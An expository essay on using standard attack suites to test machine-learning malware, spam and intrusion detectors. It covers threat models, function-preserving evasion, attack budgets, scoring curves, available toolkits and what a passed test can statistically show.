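# Standard attack suites as a security test for machine-learning malware, intrusion and spam detectors

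## What is being tested, and the case for a standard attack suite

Antivirus products, spam filters and network intrusion detectors increasingly rely on machine learning to decide what to block. A *security classifier* is a model trained on examples to label files, messages or traffic as malicious or benign. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, list Cylance, CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Microsoft among the vendors whose antivirus products use such models. Older antivirus software matched files against signatures, which are patterns that identify known threats, and missed new malware until somebody wrote a signature for it. A trained model can flag a file that nobody has catalogued, but attackers can keep altering a malicious file until the model labels it benign.

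One way to deal with this, proposed in network security, is to run an *attack suite* against a classifier before it goes into service. An attack suite is a documented, repeatable set of attacks, run in the same way against every classifier under test. How useful the test is depends on how the classifier reaches its answer and what an attacker can change.

### How a malware detector reaches its verdict

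*EMBER2024* is a convenient example because Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) released a detector and described the data behind it. Every day from September 2023 to December 2024, they recorded files that had just first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploads with about 70 antivirus products. They checked the scan results again at least 90 days later. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it on a scan at least 30 days after its first appearance, and malicious if five or more unrelated products flagged it. They discarded files that fell in between. The labels therefore record what existing products eventually agreed on, so malware that all of them still missed would be labelled benign.

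The detector examines a file without running it. For a Windows program, software turns the file into a list of 2,568 numbers describing its size, header fields, text patterns, digital signature and other properties. The learning algorithm builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it, until their combined output separates the malicious training files from the benign ones. Joyce and colleagues used the first 52 weeks of files, about 2.6 million, for training and the last 12 weeks for testing.

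For a new file x, the trees produce a score, s(x), and the detector raises an alarm when s(x) is at least a chosen threshold t. The detection rate is the share of malicious files that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of benign files that do. Lowering t raises both. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the EMBER2024 model detects 94.48% of the malicious test files at a false positive rate of 1%. At that threshold, the detector misses about 552 of every 10,000 malicious files and raises a false alarm on about 100 of every 10,000 benign ones.

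A false positive rate of 1% is high when almost all files are harmless. Suppose a company scans a million files and 100 of them are malicious. The detector catches about 94 of those but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Biggio mentions this base-rate problem in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* as one of the common errors in evaluating security classifiers. When malicious events are very rare, even extremely low false positive rates can be unacceptable. The remedy is to raise the threshold, but then an attacker doesn't have to lower a malicious file's score as much to evade detection.

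### When the attacker chooses the next file

Test-set figures measure how a detector performs on files that people have already collected. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) point out that machine-learning developers have traditionally assumed a benign environment during both training and evaluation. That assumption leaves out anyone who deliberately changes the inputs, as malware authors do.

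Harder test files are useful but limited. EMBER2024 includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first, and the model's detection rate drops substantially on them. But these files weren't designed to evade this particular model, and an attacker with access to it might evade it more often.

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) shows that two malware detectors can be equally accurate on ordinary files but differ widely in how well they resist attack. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same files, including a tree model of the kind just described and MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. On ordinary test files, both scored 0.99 on F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Ponte and colleagues then altered malicious files by growing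 amounts, tracked how many each detector still caught, and summarised the resulting curve as a number between 0 and 1. The tree model scored 0.80 and MalConv 0.18, a difference that a buyer could not have seen from the accuracy figures alone.

Ordinary testing measures the share of malicious files for which s(x) reaches t. Testing under attack measures a smaller share, the files for which s(x′) reaches t for *every* altered version x′ that the attacker could produce, because a single version scoring below t is enough to evade detection. The first share can therefore be very high while the second is close to zero.

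An *evasion attack* is a change to a malicious input that keeps its harmful function but makes the classifier label it benign. In a *poisoning attack*, the attacker tampers with the training data before or during training.

Attacks on these detectors must keep the harmful function intact, unlike the better-known attacks on image classifiers. A picture is still a picture after any pixel changes colour, but Rosenberg and colleagues note that changing an arbitrary byte in a program may make it crash or do something else entirely. A *function-preserving change* is an alteration after which the malicious input still does what its maker intended. Much of the research alters only the list of numbers that the classifier reads, without producing a file or network packet that would yield those numbers. Rosenberg and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the published attacks on network intrusion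 detectors and cyber-physical systems produced a working input. They consider the rest mostly hypothetical, and a suite of such attacks would measure a danger that may not exist.

### What the attacker knows and may change

A test result means little without a *threat model*, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted changes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning under much the same headings, and also by the stage of the system's life at which they happen.

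The tester's knowledge of the model matters most. In *white-box* testing the tester has full knowledge, while in *black-box* testing the tester sees only the model's answers. Rosenberg and colleagues place an attacker who can read the model's numerical score in an intermediate "gray-box" class, but Ponte and colleagues call the same attacker black-box. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that real attackers often have white-box knowledge, although an insider might, and a patient outsider might reconstruct part of the model.

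The *attack budget* is the limit set on an attack, such as the number of bytes it can change or queries it can send. Queries are limited in practice because a cloud service may charge for each one and may stop answering a computer that sends a burst of near-identical files.

A small demonstration in *secml-malware* (Demetrio and Biggio, 2021), the paper that introduced their library of attacks on Windows malware detectors, shows how much these choices matter. The target was again MalConv, which detected all of the malicious files before they were altered. One family of attacks adds optimised bytes to the end of a file. With black-box access and 500 queries, these attacks left detection at 100%, but with white-box access they cut it to 45%. A different black-box attack, which adds content taken from harmless programs, cut detection to 14% after ten queries and 12% after 500. The demonstration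 covers one older network, chosen for simplicity, and the numbers are no guide to commercial products. They do show that a tester could conclude either that MalConv withstands black-box attacks or that it fails against them, depending on which attack the tester picked.

### How closely the attack follows the target

Attacks also differ in how much they respond to the classifier in front of them, and people use the word "adaptive" loosely for several levels of this. Three kinds of test need separate names:

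- A *fixed sample set* consists of attack inputs made once and replayed unchanged against every classifier. The EMBER2024 challenge set works this way. So does a *transfer attack*, prepared on one model and then tried on another, if the tester replays the same files against everyone.
- A *target-optimised attack* is a known attack method that searches for inputs using the answers of the classifier under test. The method stays the same from one product to the next, while the files it produces differ. The 500-query attacks on MalConv belong here.
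- A *defence-aware attack* is one designed for one defence by someone who knows how that defence works. Rosenberg and colleagues call the attacker's position "transparent-box": full knowledge of the model and of whatever protects it.

An *adaptive attacker* is a person or group that studies the defence and changes method in response. They may therefore use any attack that works, including all three kinds above and methods that no tester has thought of.

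This distinction affects how results should be read. Ponte and colleagues could not run their searches directly against detectors built to carry mathematical guarantees, because this took too much computation. They tested these detectors only on files prepared against other models, and acknowledge that this may have favoured those detectors. Biggio, summarising other researchers' advice, reports that data collected beforehand cannot capture evasion attempts and that testers must simulate them against the particular system. If that is right, a fixed sample set is the weakest form of suite, even though it needs the fewest resources and is the easiest to repeat exactly. Automated searches fit into a standard suite fairly easily, but defence-aware attacks fit badly because somebody has to study each new defence before the attack exists.

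### The comparison with penetration testing

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) defines it as planning, generating and executing "all possible attacks that can exploit existing vulnerabilities", though actual tests are narrower. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) describes automated tests, in which tools work through predefined cases for known vulnerabilities, and manual tests, in which a person works either systematically or by exploring. It distinguishes both from a vulnerability scan, which looks for weaknesses without exploiting them.

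A standard attack suite corresponds to the automated part of a penetration test. It exploits the weaknesses it finds by producing inputs that get past the classifier, but it has no equivalent of the human tester who notices something odd and investigates. Red teaming is closer to what that tester does. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe it as an independent security team exploiting a system by any means possible, and call it industry standard for critical security applications.

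Practitioners have made the comparison with penetration testing for some time. *Metasploit for Machine Learning*, a blog post, presents a toolkit called Deep-Pwning as the counterpart of Metasploit, the widely used collection of ready-made network exploits. Demetrio and Biggio put "pentesting" in the title of their paper. Rosenberg and colleagues review attacks on malware detectors, intrusion detectors and other security systems, and conclude that defenders should proactively assess their systems' robustness, as traditional security does with penetration testing. They offer this as a closing lesson and do not specify what the test should contain. Attack tests on security products are older than the comparison, going back to at least 2004.

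An earlier call for something close to a suite came from a September 2012 workshop at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. According to Dagstuhl's summary, the machine learning and computer security researchers who attended identified a need for benchmarks to assess an algorithm's security. They also wanted a proper definition of the security objective, without which a benchmark is hard to interpret. *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013), the manifesto that followed, starts from the same worry that adversaries evade learning systems by changing their behaviour in response to them. Its abstract, however, calls for formal methods with provable security guarantees and does not mention penetration testing.

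### What a shared suite would provide

The most immediate benefit of a standard attack suite is that it would let readers compare results across studies. Ponte and colleagues found that earlier studies of malware detectors used different data, alarm thresholds and attack settings, with some testing on as few as 104 samples and others on thousands. Each result may be sound, but together they don't show which detector is better. The abstract of CPS-VO's *Panel* on machine learning and security describes the same gap, and adds that evaluations use off-the-shelf, "non-intelligent" malware, which leaves open how well the results would hold against adversaries who adapt. Shared tests of accuracy have a precedent in *EMBER*, for which Anderson and Roth (2018) released data from 1.1 million files in the hope that a common benchmark would do for malware detection what such benchmarks had done for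 computer vision.

A standard suite also carries a risk, because an error in it would affect every product tested. Giovanni Apruzzese described a similar problem with benchmark datasets in a talk recorded in *Security of Machine Learning*, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues' report of a 2022 seminar. He argued that reviewers grow so familiar with these datasets that they stop asking how anyone collected them, and that some popular ones contain documented flaws.

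A repeatable suite also lets a vendor test again after each update. Malware detectors need frequent updates because malware changes. The tree model that scored 0.99 for Ponte and colleagues on files from its own period scored 0.78 on files from 2019 to 2022. Nothing guarantees that a retrained model will resist attacks as well as its predecessor did. Software developers handle the same problem by rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the code changes. *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (2021) applies this practice to models. One team devises a set of standard attacks, and another builds the model and defends it against them. If a fix would reduce performance too much, the attack goes to a review board as a known risk. This arrangement is attractive because someone has to take responsibility for deciding what to do about a failed test. However, the paper offers it as a proposal,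 without evidence that teams working this way ship safer models.

Testing with known attacks also takes little effort. The attack that cut MalConv's detection rate from 100% to 14% needed ten queries, and Demetrio and Biggio published the tool. A vendor can easily find a weakness of that sort in its product, and so can anyone else who gets access to it. Vendors probably don't all look. At the same 2022 seminar, Kathrin Grosse reported on interviews with 15 industrial practitioners and a survey of 139 people. A third of the interviewees were concerned about attacks on machine learning, yet companies often gave them little attention compared with familiar measures such as access control. A ready-made suite would make it easier for companies to start testing.

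Buyers may gain the most from a standard attack suite, since a vendor's accuracy figure usually comes from the vendor's own files. *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (2022) describes what an independent test of network security tools involves. The testers gave each tool an identical copy of the traffic on a test network. Most of the tools needed several weeks to learn what normal activity looked like before the automated attacks could begin. Any machine the testers added had to be indistinguishable from those already there, or a tool might have learned to spot the test equipment instead of the attack. Few buyers could run such a test themselves, which is an argument for running one publicly and sharing the results.

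### A weaker claim and a stronger one

Supporters of attack suites can be making either of two claims. The weaker one is that a suite finds flaws. This is easy to defend, because a single working malicious file that the detector labels benign establishes a flaw, whatever else the suite leaves out. The weaker claim is enough to support every benefit above except the buyer's.

The stronger claim is that passing establishes security, and buyers rely on some version of it when they trust a product because it passed. The claim holds only if the attacks in the suite represent everything an adaptive attacker might try, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Antonio Cinà and Maura Pintor told the 2022 seminar that many defences had looked robust only because the attacks used to test them failed to work properly, and that more rigorous evaluations later broke them. Goodfellow and colleagues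 want tools that verify a model's behaviour, and argue that these, unlike current testing practices, could eventually give defenders a lasting advantage. Rosenberg and colleagues support proactive testing but say it is still an open question how to measure robustness in security. An attacker can add thousands of harmless strings to a program without anyone noticing, while one small change elsewhere may take weeks of work, and there is no accepted way to compare the effort the two require. Withstanding every attack that changes no more than a set number of bytes is a well-defined test, but the byte limit does not measure how hard a real attacker would have to work to get past the product.

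## How an attack suite is built and scored

Developers can test a spam filter or malware detector against attacks that nobody has yet launched by guessing what an attacker would do. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) sets out a procedure for doing this before a classifier goes into service. Designers normally wait until an attack gets through, then study it and retrain the classifier. In this procedure, the designer instead describes an attacker in advance, works out how that attacker would change the data, builds training and test sets containing those changes, and measures the classifier on them in the usual way.

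Because the procedure applies to any classifier, it leaves open the hardest part, which is how to simulate the attacks. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that it gives only high-level guidance on this, since the details depend on the application. A working suite needs a threat model, a set of permitted changes, a way of searching among them, a check that the altered input still works, a budget, a score and a report. A poor choice in any of these can make a weak classifier look strong.

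### The threat model

Biggio and colleagues describe the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Knowledge has five parts: the training data, the features the classifier reads, the type of learning algorithm, the classifier's learned parameters, and any answers the attacker can get by querying the classifier. Capability covers whether the attacker can tamper with the training data or only with later inputs, how many inputs the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can change and by how much. They assume the attacker is rational, so in simple cases a designer who has specified the goal, knowledge and capability can calculate the best attack.

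Their spam example, one of the simple cases, used 20,000 emails in order of arrival, the first 10,000 for training and the rest for testing. It compared eight models, built from two kinds of linear classifier, each with four vocabularies of between 1,000 and 20,000 words. A linear classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words present. The simulated attacker knew every weight and could add or disguise up to a set number of words in each spam message. Without an attack, the eight models performed about equally well, so a designer going by ordinary tests could have picked any of them. Changing 30 to 50 words per message got all the spam through, but the performance of one model, with a 20,000-word vocabulary, fell more slowly than that of the other seven.

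The same procedure covers poisoning. Biggio and colleagues compared two values for one setting of a network intrusion detector that learns what normal traffic looks like. The detector did slightly better with the first value in ordinary tests, but worse once attack samples made up about 1% of the training data. With the second value, its performance barely changed until that share passed 30%. The right choice depends on whether an attacker could plausibly supply 1% of the training traffic, which the test can't measure.

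*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide written mainly with image classifiers in mind, advises testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. It discusses only white-box testing, on the grounds that a classifier that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, but not the reverse. A suite for commercial products could follow this advice only if vendors handed over their models.

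They also hold that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model does not refute the claim made for that defence. This is awkward for a standard suite, which tests every product against the same threat model, whatever its vendor promised. Buyers comparing products will want a common test, but a vendor whose product fails can fairly reply that it never claimed to resist the attacks tested.

### Real inputs and lists of features

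Most security classifiers, such as the EMBER2024 detector, take a list of features as input instead of the file or connection. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) writes this as C(E(t)), where t is the traffic, E extracts the features and C is the classifier. An attack can alter the traffic t or the list E(t). Altering the list is much easier, because a search can treat the numbers like the pixels of an image. However, the altered list may be one that no real traffic could produce.

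An intrusion detector might read the number of packets in a connection, the total bytes and the average packet size. If an attack on the list raises only the average, the result is a set of three values that no connection can have. Published attacks contain errors of this sort. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a systematic review, describes a method borrowed from image research that puts other values into features that can only be 0 or 1. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) records an attack that introduced negative values into traffic features. According to *SoK* (2023), freely generated changes mostly produce harmless or impossible connections, and occasionally a realistic one by chance. The harmless connections are also useless to an attacker because they no longer do any damage.

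*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises the conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set for an attack on real inputs. The attacker must be able to make the change, the input must keep its meaning or function, the change must survive any processing before classification, and the result must look plausible. Editing a real object to shift one feature also shifts others, and some of those shifts may raise the score again. Success rates measured on feature lists therefore systematically overestimate what an attacker could achieve with real inputs.

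This weakens much of the evidence on network and industrial detectors, because Rosenberg and colleagues found real inputs in fewer than a tenth of the attacks on them. They attribute this to the difficulty of reconstructing a full stream of traffic from its features. Email is simpler because the features are mostly words, and the spam attack described above could work on word lists directly. The survey dates from 2021, but in 2024 *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* still found several studies that ignored the constraints on features and the dependencies between them.

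*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack on live traffic by Tan and colleagues, who accepted that an attacker can change only outgoing packets, and only when sending them. The attack achieved an evasion rate of at least 64.2% on most of the classifiers they tried.

*CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) mostly takes a middle course, searching over the feature list and then mapping the result back to permitted values. For network traffic, its software changes the features that an attacker can set independently and recalculates those that follow from them. It leaves unchanged the features outside the attacker's control and those that depend on the actual packets. This would rule out the impossible average in the example above, but real changes to the packets could well alter the packet-dependent features too.

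The 2021 review argues that attacks on feature lists help designers even when nobody could carry them out. This is partly right, because a classifier that withstood every list within the budget would also withstand the lists an attacker could actually produce. But failing such a test proves much less, and no practical search covers every list.

Training a model on altered lists can also give a false sense of security. Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *URET*, tested this defence on real altered inputs. The model's accuracy on those inputs rose only from 19% to 29%, while its accuracy on unaltered inputs fell from 92% to 82%.

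### Manipulations and the search among them

Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, divide an attack into a set of practical manipulations and an optimiser. The manipulations are changes that suit the type of input and keep its function. The optimiser is a search program that chooses among them. Let h(x; δ) be the file x after a manipulation with settings δ. The optimiser then looks for the δ that minimises the detector's score,

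s(h(x; δ)), subject to g(δ) ≤ ε,

where g measures the size of the change and ε is the budget. (Demetrio and colleagues write this as maximising the detector's error, which for a malicious file has the same aim.) In the usual attack on an image, h simply adds δ to the pixels. For a Windows program, it might fill parts of the file that Windows ignores.

This division suits a standard suite because specialists can work out the safe manipulations once for each file format, and testers can then change the optimiser to suit the detector. With white-box access to a neural network, the optimiser can use the gradient, which gives the direction of change that lowers the score fastest. Tree models have no usable gradient, and black-box testers can't see one, so the optimiser tries variants and uses the detector's outputs to guide the search. Eykholt and colleagues treat the problem as finding a route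 through a graph in which each point is a version of the input and each link is a permitted change. Their toolkit offers several ways to choose the next link. Trying every link is the slowest and most accurate, while choosing at random is the fastest but succeeds least often.

A poor search makes a detector look robust, and Carlini and colleagues list ways to detect this. If doubling the number of search steps raises the success rate, the search was stopping too early. The tester should also confirm that the attack works on an undefended model. White-box attacks should succeed more often than black-box ones, and if they don't, something is probably obstructing the white-box search.

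The last check only makes sense when both attacks are allowed to make the same changes. In the MalConv demonstration, the best black-box attack beat the white-box one, but the two added different kinds of content, so the result isn't evidence that the white-box search was faulty.

### Checking that the altered input still works

A suite can protect an input's function either by using only manipulations that should be safe by design or by running every altered file in a sandbox, an isolated computer where testers watch what a program does. Demetrio and colleagues compare their attack with earlier published ones. Their own manipulations follow the rules of the file format and need no sandbox. An earlier attack by Anderson and colleagues, which used a learning agent to choose the changes, could break the program and had to validate it in a sandbox at every step.

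Safety by design is faster, but it works only if the designer understood the format and the file follows it. Ponte and colleagues excluded packed programs, whose contents are compressed or disguised, from their attack tests because the attacks might corrupt them, so their robustness scores don't cover packed malware. Eykholt and colleagues let users write their own manipulations and constraints. The altered inputs are then correct by the user's definition, and a mistake in that definition affects every result.

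One successful run in a sandbox doesn't prove that malware would work on a victim's computer, because, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, a program may behave differently depending on the input it receives. For network attacks, the equivalent check is whether the intrusion still succeeds against its target.

However the tester checks that altered files still work, a file that fails the check should count as a failed attack. Suppose an attack gets 40 of 100 files past a detector but breaks 15 of those 40. The attack succeeds on 25 files, but a suite without the check would report 40.

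### The budget, and why the smallest change misleads

Image researchers usually ask how small a change can be and still fool the classifier. Carlini and colleagues explain that limiting the size of the change rests on the assumption that a small change leaves the true answer the same, so a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. They add that malware may not need such a limit, because the altered program must instead keep its malicious behaviour.

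The size of a change to a program is a bad guide to whether the program will still work. One misplaced byte can stop it from running, while a large block of added data may have no effect. Size also doesn't measure how noticeable the change is, because nobody looks at a program's bytes the way they look at a photograph. Demetrio and colleagues limited one attack on neural networks to 4 KB of added content. Another attack, against a tree model, added 700 KB on average, which they still call small. Ranking the two detectors by bytes added would show which needed the larger change, but an attacker may find 700 KB no harder to add than 4 KB.

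For some features, "small" has no clear meaning. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a detector that watches the requests a program makes to Windows. If an attacker replaces a request to write a file, it is not obvious whether a request to read a file is a smaller change than a request to write to the Windows registry, where the system keeps its settings. The first still acts on a file but changes the operation, while the second still writes but to a different place.

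A better budget would measure the attacker's effort, but there is no accepted measure, so researchers rely on experts' opinions. Effort is hard to measure because it depends on the file format and on the tools an attacker already has. A tool that automates a difficult change removes most of the effort for the next attacker.

In the meantime, suite builders count what they can. For malware, Demetrio and colleagues use the edit distance, which is the smallest number of byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the original file into the altered one. Eykholt and colleagues limit the number of manipulations, although a manipulation may be anything from changing a single character to reworking part of a program. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* criticises earlier attacks for placing no limit on extra traffic or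 delay, both of which are a burden to the attacker. Queries are also a burden. These quantities don't convert into one another, so it is better to report each one than to combine them into a single figure.

### The security evaluation curve

Testing at a single attack budget can mislead, because two detectors may perform equally at that budget and very differently at another. The *security evaluation curve* plots the detection rate against the attack budget. It starts at the ordinary detection rate, where the budget is zero, and falls as the attacker is allowed to make more changes. The tester has to fix the alarm threshold beforehand, preferably at the same false positive rate for every product. Otherwise, a vendor could improve its curve by raising more false alarms.

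The spam experiment produced a curve of this kind. Its budget was the number of changed words, and it plotted a measure of detection at low false positive rates instead of a single detection rate. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that such curves should be the main tool for evaluating robustness, and notes that attacks can only estimate them. A search may miss an evasive version that exists within the budget, so the measured curve can lie above the true one but not below it.

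*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a study of image classifiers, adds a second curve that plots accuracy against the number of attack steps. A defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps is more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after ten. This curve is arguably more useful in security than in image research, since every step of a black-box attack uses up queries.

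Benchmarks often reduce the curve to the area beneath it, which loses information. For example, with a maximum budget of 20 KB, a detector that catches every file with up to 10 KB of changes and none beyond that would have an area of 0.5, and so would a detector that catches half the files at every budget. A buyer who expects attackers to add no more than 5 KB should prefer the first. The area also depends on where the horizontal axis ends. Ponte and colleagues end it at the largest edit distance that any of their attacks produced, so adding an attack that makes larger changes could alter every detector's score.

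### Combining several attacks into one score

A suite contains several attacks, and the way the tester combines them can matter as much as the attacks themselves. An attacker needs only one that works on the file at hand. The score should therefore count a file as detected only if the detector catches every altered version of it:

(1/n) Σᵢ minₐ 1[f(a(xᵢ)) = malicious].

Here n is the number of malicious files, xᵢ is one of them, a(xᵢ) is that file after attack a, and f is the detector's verdict. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the detector classifies the altered file as malicious and 0 otherwise. The minimum over the attacks is 0 if any attack succeeds. The list of attacks should include "no change", so that files the detector misses even without an attack count as missed.

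Suppose a detector catches all 100 malicious files when they are unaltered, and each of two attacks then gets ten of them through. A file-by-file score counts a file as missed if either attack succeeds on it, so detection under attack is 90% if both attacks succeed on the same ten files and 80% if they succeed on different ones. Averaging the two attacks, or reporting only the more successful one, gives 90% in both cases. Carlini and colleagues recommend the file-by-file score for this reason. Zhang and colleagues use the same rule when they measure resistance to all their attacks at once, whereas Ponte and colleagues take the average over all the altered files.

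The example also shows why more attacks don't necessarily make a test more demanding. Carlini and colleagues warn against running many nearly identical attacks, which tend to succeed on the same files. Ten versions of one method might leave the score at 90%, while one attack of a different kind lowers it to 80%.

Adding an attack can lower this score but never raise it. Two products are therefore comparable only if they faced the same version of the suite, since a vendor could improve its score by leaving out an attack. The file-by-file score also applies to an attacker who can try every attack on each file. If each of two attacks may send 500 queries, the combined score applies to an attacker with up to 1,000, and the report should state that total.

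### What the report has to contain

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that tests of attacks have often lacked common standards for the models and measures, the correctness of the attack code, and the amount of computation each attack may use. A suite sets these standards for everyone, but readers still need to know what they are. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report the threat model, the accuracy without an attack, every attack setting, and a curve of attack success against budget that extends to the point where the attacks always succeed. If success never reaches 100% even with a very large budget, they suspect that the attack is faulty.

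That last rule needs some adjustment for malware, because an attack limited to adding content to a file might never defeat a detector that ignores the added content, however large the budget. The tester then needs other evidence that the search works. Carlini and colleagues suggest building a deliberately broken model and confirming that the attack defeats it. They also warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item.

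They also want researchers to publish their code and trained models so that others can find mistakes. In security this is risky, because working attack code helps attackers too. Eykholt and colleagues report that Pierazzi and colleagues share their code only with academic researchers, for ethical reasons. Whoever runs a standard suite would also have to decide how much to publish. Publishing everything would let vendors tune their products to the test and give attackers free tools, but buyers can't check the score if little is published.

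### The available toolkits

Several toolkits automate parts of this work. Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016) describe AdversariaLib as the first open-source library to implement the 2014 procedure. The table compares it with four others.

| Toolkit | What it alters | What it includes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversariaLib | Feature lists | One gradient-based evasion attack, usable on the target or on a copy of it | Poisoning attacks and defences, left for later versions |
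| Deep-Pwning | Inputs to machine-learning models in general | A framework for experiments | Much of what a finished product would need, by its own description |
| URET | Text, tables, Windows files and any other input for which the user defines changes | Several search methods, user-defined constraints, support for training on altered inputs | Poisoning attacks, and any guarantee that the user's definitions are right |
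| CARE | Mainly feature lists, mapped back to permitted values | 15 attacks, 8 defences and 12 detectors, with data on malware, network traffic and spam | Real altered inputs for most of its attacks |
| secml-malware | Windows programs | White-box and black-box attacks, with most of the published manipulations | Every other kind of input |

The broader toolkits mostly work on feature lists, while secml-malware, which specialises in malware, produces real files. URET comes closest to doing both, but users must supply the expertise for each new kind of input. Eykholt and colleagues contrast URET with Microsoft's Counterfit, which gives security staff a simple way to run attacks from three existing libraries. Those attacks operate on features, so Counterfit can't handle program files, and it also can't enforce dependencies between features. Secml-malware has a companion tool, ToucanStrike, that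 lets testers run attacks by typing commands instead of writing code.

CARE is the only one of the five whose makers present it as a test against "adaptive attackers". Its most advanced attack combines several known methods and adjusts the weight of each according to how the target responds. It is therefore target-optimised and stronger than any fixed mixture of those methods, but it is not defence-aware.

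There is little evidence that attack toolkits are maintained. Malware researchers still use maltorch, a library for testing Windows malware detectors, and Ponte and colleagues ran all their experiments with it in 2026. Whether the five toolkits in the table are still maintained is unconfirmed. *Metasploit for Machine Learning* quotes a description of Deep-Pwning as nowhere near "maturity or completion", and AdversariaLib's paper is a decade old. Development of research code often stops once the paper is published. When Eykholt and colleagues compared URET with five earlier tools in 2023, they rated only Counterfit as fully open source. They found that the others lacked a user guide, existed only to reproduce published results, or were private. An abandoned toolkit can still expose a weak detector, but its attacks are no longer updated, and vendors have had time to prepare for them since development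 stopped.

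## What a passed test proves, and what a mathematical guarantee proves

One successful evasion proves that a detector has a flaw, but if every attack in a suite fails, the tester learns only that those attacks failed. Trying more attacks can lower a detector's score but never raise it. If a detector catches 90% of malicious files under the suite's attacks, its detection rate against all possible attacks could be anywhere from zero to 90%. The suite's score is an upper limit on robustness, but a buyer who wants assurance needs a lower limit.

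### An old problem in testing

Ordinary software has the same problem. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, quote Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs and not their absence. They distinguish testing, or running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, from verification, or producing a convincing argument that the system won't misbehave across a very broad range of conditions. If testing finds n inputs that cause failure, at least n exist, but security requires some confidence that *at most* n exist. A model that withstands one fast attack may still fail against a slower and more thorough one.

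Goodfellow and Papernot end by presenting CleverHans, a library of standard attacks, and write that if a defence scores well against one of these attacks, "the test conclusively shows that the defense is strong". By their own earlier argument, it shows only that the defence is strong against that attack. When they wrote, almost any attack succeeded, so testing was enough to expose most models and the question of what a pass means seldom arose.

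Security researchers had met the problem earlier, with red teams. In *NSF/IARPA/NSA Workshop on the Science of Security*, a report on a November 2008 meeting of 43 researchers, Evans describes red-team exercises as "too ad hoc" to measure much beyond how easily one team broke into one system. He considers a more systematic alternative, modelled on the ratings of mechanical safes. A TL-30 safe can withstand 30 minutes of attack with specified kinds of tools. Formal evaluation schemes for security products also grade the attacker's strength. But Evans doubts that a software rating could overcome the differences in creativity between attackers. The comparison with safes is also weak because a new way of breaking software can be copied with almost no effort.

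Evans also warns that in computer security every assumption is a potential vulnerability, because a creative adversary will try to exploit it. The warning applies to both tests and proofs. One of the workshop's questions was whether anyone could prove that a system resists *every* attack in a given class. Some malware detectors now come with proofs of this kind, and the value of each proof depends on how the researchers define the class.

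### What 1,000 failed attacks can show

Statistics can turn a clean test result into an upper limit on the evasion rate if the trials are independent and the tester draws them from the population that the limit describes. Let p be the true chance that a trial ends in evasion. The chance of seeing no evasions in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

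(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.003.

A tester who sees no evasions in 1,000 trials can put the evasion rate at no more than about 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce at least one evasion in more than 95% of such tests.

This is less reassuring if the attacker also gets 1,000 tries. At a true evasion rate of 0.3%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is about 95% (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). Keeping that chance below 5% would require an evasion rate under about 0.005%, and a tester would need roughly 58,000 trials without an evasion to support a claim that the rate is that low.

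Trials in an attack suite are seldom independent. If a tester makes 20 similar alterations to each of 50 files, and all 20 alterations of a file tend to succeed or fail together, the 1,000 trials give little more information than 50 independent ones. The upper limit is then about 5.8%.

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) ran eight black-box attacks, each with 60 seconds to succeed, on 200 malicious files that the detector under test had already caught. One detector, an ordinary neural network that reads 40 hand-picked features, still caught all 200. That result puts the 95% upper limit on the evasion rate at about 1.5%, but only for similar files facing the same attacks with the same time limit. A second network, which Gimenez and colleagues built so that a mathematical proof would apply to it, also caught all 200, so the test couldn't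 distinguish the network with a guarantee from the one without.

A tester can draw malicious files at random from a large collection and reasonably generalise from the sample to the collection. Attacks can't be sampled this way because nobody has a collection of all possible attacks. A suite contains attacks that researchers thought of and published, and no formula extends a detector's results on them to unpublished attacks.

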